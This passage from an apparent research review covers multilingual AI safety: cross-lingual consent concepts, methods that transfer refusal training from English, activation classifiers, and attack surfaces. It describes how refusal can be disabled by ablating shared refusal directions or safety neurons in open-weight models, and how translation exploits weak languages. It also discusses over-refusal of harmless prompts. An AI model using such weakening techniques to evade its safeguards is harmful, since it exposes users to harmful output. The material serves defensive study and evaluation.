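| Relatives agreed, patient not asked | 2, 2 | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 6 |
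| Native speakers' ratings of that case | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |

The direction in the second column responds more to harm than to agreement. It gives a refused act with a mild result 7 points and an agreed act with a harmful result only 2. Agreement raises the score by (8 + 2)/2 − (7 + 1)/2 = 1 point, while a harmful result lowers it by 6. The two languages share a harm signal, and the direction fails the second pass mark in both. A hurried researcher who looked only at the cosines and the gap between the first and last kinds of prompt would miss this, because the second column has the highest cosine and the gap is 7 points in every column.

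In the third column, the languages agree on all the clear cases and differ only when relatives decide for the patient. A study that left out the cases where relatives decide would have reported a fully shared concept of consent. We don't know whether Swahili speakers would really rate these cases higher than English speakers.

### Telling an error from a difference in meaning

The native speakers' ratings establish that the third column shows a difference in meaning. If the model scored the relatives' decision 2 in English and 6 in Swahili but both groups of speakers rated it 2, the model would be wrong in Swahili. If the model scored it 2 in both languages but English speakers rated it 2 and Swahili speakers rated it 6, the model would be applying the English speakers' view to Swahili prompts. This second error is easier to miss because the model would look consistent across languages.

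Researchers need to put model scores and human ratings on a common scale before comparing them. The answers from Arbel's models indicated less consent than people's answers did, even where they followed the human pattern, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model has a different concept of consent. Researchers can use the clear cases in each language to work out which human rating each score corresponds to, then apply that mapping to the disputed cases.

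The ratings also need checking, because an average of 6 could mean that most Swahili speakers are unsure, or that half of them chose 10 and half chose 2. In the second case, Swahili speakers share no single standard for the model to meet. The first question, whether the person said yes, helps catch bad wording. If English and Swahili speakers agree on what the patient said but disagree on whether it gave the surgeon the right to operate, they understood the facts and differ about consent.

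*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is worth paying for native speakers' answers in each language. It compared 13 models' moral judgements with the majority view of native speakers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Each language had its own human answers, so the gap can't be the result of judging every language by English speakers' answers. But the models may have looked worse in Hindi partly because Hindi speakers disagreed more with one another. The test should therefore also measure how well one native speaker's answers predict the majority view of the others, which would show how high a model could reasonably score.

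Differences between two groups' ratings are also much noisier than the ratings themselves. Suppose the average ratings have a reliability of 0.9 in each language, equal spread, and a correlation of 0.8 between languages. The reliability of the differences is then

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 0.5$$

so half of the apparent variation in how the two groups disagree would be noise. More raters would help, and so would more cases on which the groups are likely to disagree, such as decisions by relatives, approval after the fact and agreement obtained by a lie. A pilot study can find these cases, but its ratings should not count towards the final result, because cases picked for a large disagreement will partly owe it to chance.

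## What shared geometry means for defense and attack

If a model uses the same internal directions for English and Swahili, some of the protection that developers train in English should also work in Swahili. But someone who finds a way to switch off refusal in English may also be able to switch it off in Swahili. Separate mechanisms would limit how far such an attack spreads, but developers would then have to build and test protection in every language.

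Most recent work tries to make representations more similar across languages, so that more languages benefit from English safety training. The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply. This rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that refused every Swahili prompt would have a rate of zero in Swahili. A convincing test also measures refusals of harmless requests and includes languages that were not used in the training.

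### Pulling translations onto one line

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes the most direct use of shared geometry. Bu, Liu and colleagues start with ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one, using 2,835 prompts in English only. They then add a consistency loss, a penalty that grows when translations of the same prompt produce different activations.

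For each prompt, they take the final layer's activation at the last token in ten languages, pass it through a learned linear projection and scale the result to length 1. The ten vectors form the columns of a matrix, whose singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ measure how far the vectors spread along successive perpendicular directions. If all ten lie on one line, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The loss for one prompt is

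$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between the singular values. With two languages whose vectors have a cosine of $c$, where $c$ is positive, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. If $\tau$ is 0.2, raising the cosine from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.005. A cosine of −0.9 would give the same low loss, because opposite vectors also lie on one line, but translations are unlikely to start out that way.

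The geometric claim is that prompts with matching activations will get matching replies. The projection could lower the loss without much change to the model, by discarding whatever differs between languages. The high similarities that Bu and colleagues report after training are therefore weaker evidence than the change in the model's replies. These are the averages over languages for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

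| Training | Safe replies | Multilingual knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 55.2 |
| English preferences only | 66.4 | 54.6 |
| With the consistency loss | 95.9 | 52.7 |
| Same, without the projection | 98.1 | 47.4 |
| Direct penalty on low cosines | 98.1 | 45.9 |
| Consistency loss, 30% of translated sentences corrupted | 96.6 | 45.8 |

Training with the loss made the model much safer and slightly reduced its multilingual knowledge. Stricter versions added about two more points of safety but reduced multilingual knowledge much more. English knowledge barely changed. Gemma-2-9B also became safer, and its multilingual score rose from 49.3 to 54.6.

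Some of the gain may come from replacing nonsense with refusals. Before training, only 6 percent of Qwen's Swahili replies counted as safe on this benchmark, but only 31 percent counted as unsafe on another, MultiJail. MultiJail has a separate category for irrelevant or nonsensical replies, so many of the "unsafe" replies on the first benchmark may have been incoherent, although the prompts also differed.

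MultiJail also covered five languages that the training left out. In those languages, the attack success rate fell from 8.1 to 0.5 percent, but English preference training alone lowered it to 3.6 percent. Four of the five (Korean, Italian, Thai and Vietnamese) have plenty of text, so this is weak evidence about languages with little text, such as Swahili.

The larger gap is that Bu and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained model refuses harmless requests. Their training prompts came from a safety dataset, so the model could have learned to treat almost anything in a weaker language as a harmful English prompt. That would explain why safety hardly changed when they corrupted 30 percent of the translated sentences. They also note that the model often answers prompts in low-resource languages in English, and that it blocks harmful requests when its understanding of them is uncertain.

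### Using the layer where languages already meet

An alternative is to find the layer where the model's representations already match across languages and apply the safety training there. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pick the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning relative to language, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They train a small classifier to detect harm at that layer, then train the model to respond using the classifier's output as an extra input.

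They trained only on English, Chinese and Korean and tested seven other languages, which makes this a harder test than Bu and colleagues'. On MultiJail, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 56 to 13 percent. With six standard training methods using the same three languages, the rate was between 44 and 57 percent. General ability stayed about the same or improved, but the main results again don't include how often the model refused harmless requests.

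The two studies seem to disagree about which layers work best. Bu and colleagues got the safest models by aligning the last layers, while Yang and colleagues got their worst results there, with an attack success rate of 8.0 percent compared with 2.8 percent at the chosen layer. This is probably because the consistency loss makes representations match across languages, so it can work close to the output, whereas the classifier needs representations that already match. Both results fit the evidence that these representations are most alike in the middle layers. Bu and colleagues also found that aligning middle-to-late layers preserved multilingual knowledge better.

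Using an existing match works only if the model already understands the language. Across models in the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test, then levelled off. The method also performed poorly when working out the harmful meaning took several steps of reasoning.

### Widening the margin or moving the threshold

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) reports that harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this gap between languages correlates strongly with attack success. The proposed training uses each prompt's gap as its signal. For example, if a harmful prompt lies 12 units from the harmless region in English and 4 in Swahili, the gap is 8, and training should push harder on that prompt than on one with a gap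 of 1.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this brought attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong. The paper's abstract gives no results for refusals of harmless prompts or for languages left out of training. A wider margin should in principle reduce false refusals, because it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones instead of pushing all prompts towards refusal, but this needs to be tested on harmless prompts.

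If the main problem is instead the downward shift in harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found, moving the threshold should help without retraining. They tested this with a classifier built from the harm directions of ten high-resource languages. The method adds a shared harm direction to the activations when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes it when the classifier labels the prompt harmless.

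When 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language were used to set the threshold, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44 to 67 percent, averaged over six low-resource languages and three models. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10 to 13 percent. With a rival steering method given the same data, the models refused 53 percent of harmless prompts, which attack success rates alone would not have shown. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

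The method did worse in some cases than its averages suggest. Qwen already refused 40 percent of harmless prompts in Yoruba, and the method raised this to 49 percent. When trained without examples from the target language, the method still helped protect Qwen and Gemma, but Llama did worse than with no intervention.

The remaining failures suggest that different models need different fixes. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94 percent of the harmful prompts that still got through as harmless, so better separation or a better threshold would help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68 percent of such prompts as harmful, but the model complied even after the method added the direction. A wider margin would probably help less with those prompts.

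An alignment map can also serve as a safeguard. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) computes a map that carries the activations of harmful low-resource prompts towards the patterns that produce safe replies in high-resource languages. To protect harmless prompts, it restricts the change to the model's weights, $\Delta W$, so that ideally

$$\Delta W\, h = 0$$

for every activation $h$ in a harmless sample. The edit can then act only on the part of a harmful activation that lies outside the space those harmless activations span. If harmful and harmless Swahili prompts occupy nearly the same dimensions, little is left for the edit to act on. The method therefore needs some separation to begin with, just as a classifier does.

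### Strengthening the neurons a language shares with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, look for individual neurons that languages share, instead of shared directions. They define a neuron as one row or column of the matrices in a model's attention blocks and measure its importance by how much the output changes when they switch it off. A language's safety neurons are those that rank in the top 3 percent by importance for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. Its shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons for English.

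Zhang and colleagues claim that other languages depend on the safety neurons they share with English for refusal. Switching off these shared neurons raised attack success outside English by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, while switching off random neurons changed it by about 1 point or less. They call this damage comparable to switching off all of each language's safety neurons, but doing that raised attack success by 26 to 37 points. The two results cover somewhat different languages, and the full sets contain more neurons. Even so, much of the protection may depend on neurons that a language does not share with English.

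To strengthen the overlap, they trained only the English safety neurons, under 0.6 percent of the model's parameters, on 802 harmful prompts with safe replies and their translations. On MultiJail, the attack success rate fell from 31.5 to 2.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.9 to 8.8 percent in Qwen3-8B. Training the same number of random neurons reduced it less, to 13.1 and 19.5 percent, so the choice of neurons mattered. The translations also mattered, since training Gemma-2-9B on English data alone raised its attack success rate from 10.9 to 23.5 percent.

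Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of transfer among these studies. They left one language at a time out of the training data and tested Llama on that language. Averaged over five omitted languages, attack success fell from 31 to 6 percent on one benchmark and from 41 to 10 percent on the other. This is good evidence that the protection spreads to languages left out of training, although the training still required translations into several other languages.

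Mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed within about two points of the original models'. The paper gives examples of the trained model still answering harmless requests, but no refusal rate for them. That is a serious omission because every training example paired a harmful prompt with a safe reply, so the data had no examples of when not to refuse.

### Classifiers that read harm from activations

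A developer can instead monitor the model's activations, which cannot reduce its abilities because no weights change. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) find the layer where one direction best separates safe from unsafe prompts, then train a linear probe there. The probe needs only 200 training prompts per language. Their study, from the language-technology conference EACL, covers 16 languages other than English.

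The geometric claim is only that harm is readable within each language. Ermellino and colleagues trained a new probe for every language, so the results don't show whether an English probe would work in Thai. They tested models with at most 3 billion parameters, and their 16 languages include none of the six that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource.

F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are actually unsafe. By this measure, the logistic-regression probes in Llama-3.2-3B scored between 0.75 in Arabic and 0.84 in German. Labelling every prompt unsafe would score 0.67 if half the prompts were unsafe, and more if most were. BERT, an older model trained on English text, scored 0.74 in Thai, close to Llama's 0.77, so much of the Thai score doesn't seem to require understanding Thai.

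Ermellino and colleagues also present a test of whether the direction has causal effects. They subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the probe's direction $\hat w$ (the probe's weights $w$ scaled to length 1) from an unsafe prompt's activation $x$ and feed the result back to the same probe. But the algebra guarantees that the score will fall:

$$w \cdot (x - \alpha \hat w) = w \cdot x - \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

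A large enough $\alpha$ always flips the label because of how the probe works, so the flip doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it replies.

The main drawback of a classifier is false alarms, which look rarer on benchmarks with many harmful prompts than they would be in use. A classifier that catches 80 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.8 on an evenly split benchmark. But if 100 of every 10,000 real requests are harmful, it flags 80 of those and 1,980 harmless ones, so 96 percent of its alarms are false. If the threshold also works less well in Swahili than in English, Swahili speakers will be wrongly refused more often. A flag may be more useful if it triggers a second check instead of an automatic refusal.

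### What an attacker can reach

Open-weight models and hosted services expose different weaknesses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect and change its activations and weights, while users of a hosted service can usually only send text and read the replies.

A shared refusal direction is a single point of failure mainly for open-weight models. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* shows that one language's direction can affect refusal in many others, so someone who disables refusal in English doesn't need to know the other languages. Weakening a model's safeguards need not make it less capable. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) switched off a small set of safety neurons in a model that handles text and images. Attack success over ten languages rose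 from 20 to 58 percent when the harm was mainly in the text, but the model's mathematics score was the same as after switching off random neurons. The researchers found only moderate overlap between safety neurons across languages and types of input, so this weakness is only partly shared.

Weak separation can be exploited without access to the model's internals. If a model hardly separates harmful from harmless prompts in some language, an ordinary user of a hosted service can get a harmful reply without intending an attack. A movable refusal direction is a different weakness, and it can exist even in a language where the model separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Each weakness needs its own defense, because someone with the weights can still delete the refusal direction after the margin is widened, and making that direction harder to delete doesn't help when the model fails to detect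 the harm.

Releasing a model's weights affects which safeguards last. A provider that hosts its model can keep an activation classifier running where users can't touch it, but someone running an open-weight model can leave the classifier out. The effects of consistency training are in the weights, so they come with the download, though further training could undo them.

For a hosted service, having a separate refusal mechanism for each language can be less secure than sharing one. Suppose each of ten languages had its own mechanism, with an independent 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. The chance of at least one flaw would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent, and an attacker who can use a translator needs only one. A single shared mechanism would have a 10 percent chance of a flaw, although that flaw would affect all ten languages. Developers could also concentrate their testing on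 the one mechanism. On these assumptions sharing is the better choice, but the advantage largely disappears if an attacker can edit the weights, because they can then remove the mechanism whether or not it has a flaw.

Consistency training should make a model's failures more similar across languages. In Bu and colleagues' results for Qwen, the chance that replies to the same prompt in two languages were both safe or both unsafe rose from 50 to 97 percent. Most of these matching replies are safe, so this is an improvement. But a prompt that still gets an unsafe reply in one language is now more likely to get one in the others. It would be useful to measure how often the model still refuses after one direction is removed, both before and after such training, since removing a direction could do more damage if languages share it more fully.

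### Whose norms spread with the protection

Tying every language to English safety training could also spread English speakers' views of what is harmful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of enforcing "anglocentric safety norms" and call for cultural checks. Bu and colleagues used grading instructions that favor replies "showcasing globally acceptable values", which presumes such values exist for every topic on the list, including controversial politics. Their loss also penalizes any difference between languages. If families in two countries reasonably want different advice about telling a parent of a terminal diagnosis, the training pushes the model to treat both requests alike.

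But speakers of low-resource languages already have less protection, since the models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests in those languages. Few people would defend that gap as respect for local values when the request is for help with poisoning someone. For harms that nearly everyone recognises, extending safeguards from English is better than waiting for a full safety dataset in each language.

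This reply is much weaker for disputed topics, and it doesn't help with harms that English data doesn't cover. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned harmful prompts into templates, translated them into 60 languages and filled the gaps with local people, places and other details, some harmful and some benign. For several models, attacks that failed in English succeeded after translation, and the localised versions exposed failures that translation alone had missed. Training on the templates improved safety outside English. These results support Oppong and colleagues' call for safety training that includes local expressions of harm.

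Developers could apply a consistency loss only to prompts that native speakers in each country independently judge harmful. For disputed prompts, local raters could decide what a good reply looks like, and the model could answer differently in different places. The harmless prompts need local writers too, because a translated English set won't show whether the model has started refusing ordinary questions about a local medicine, festival or political party.
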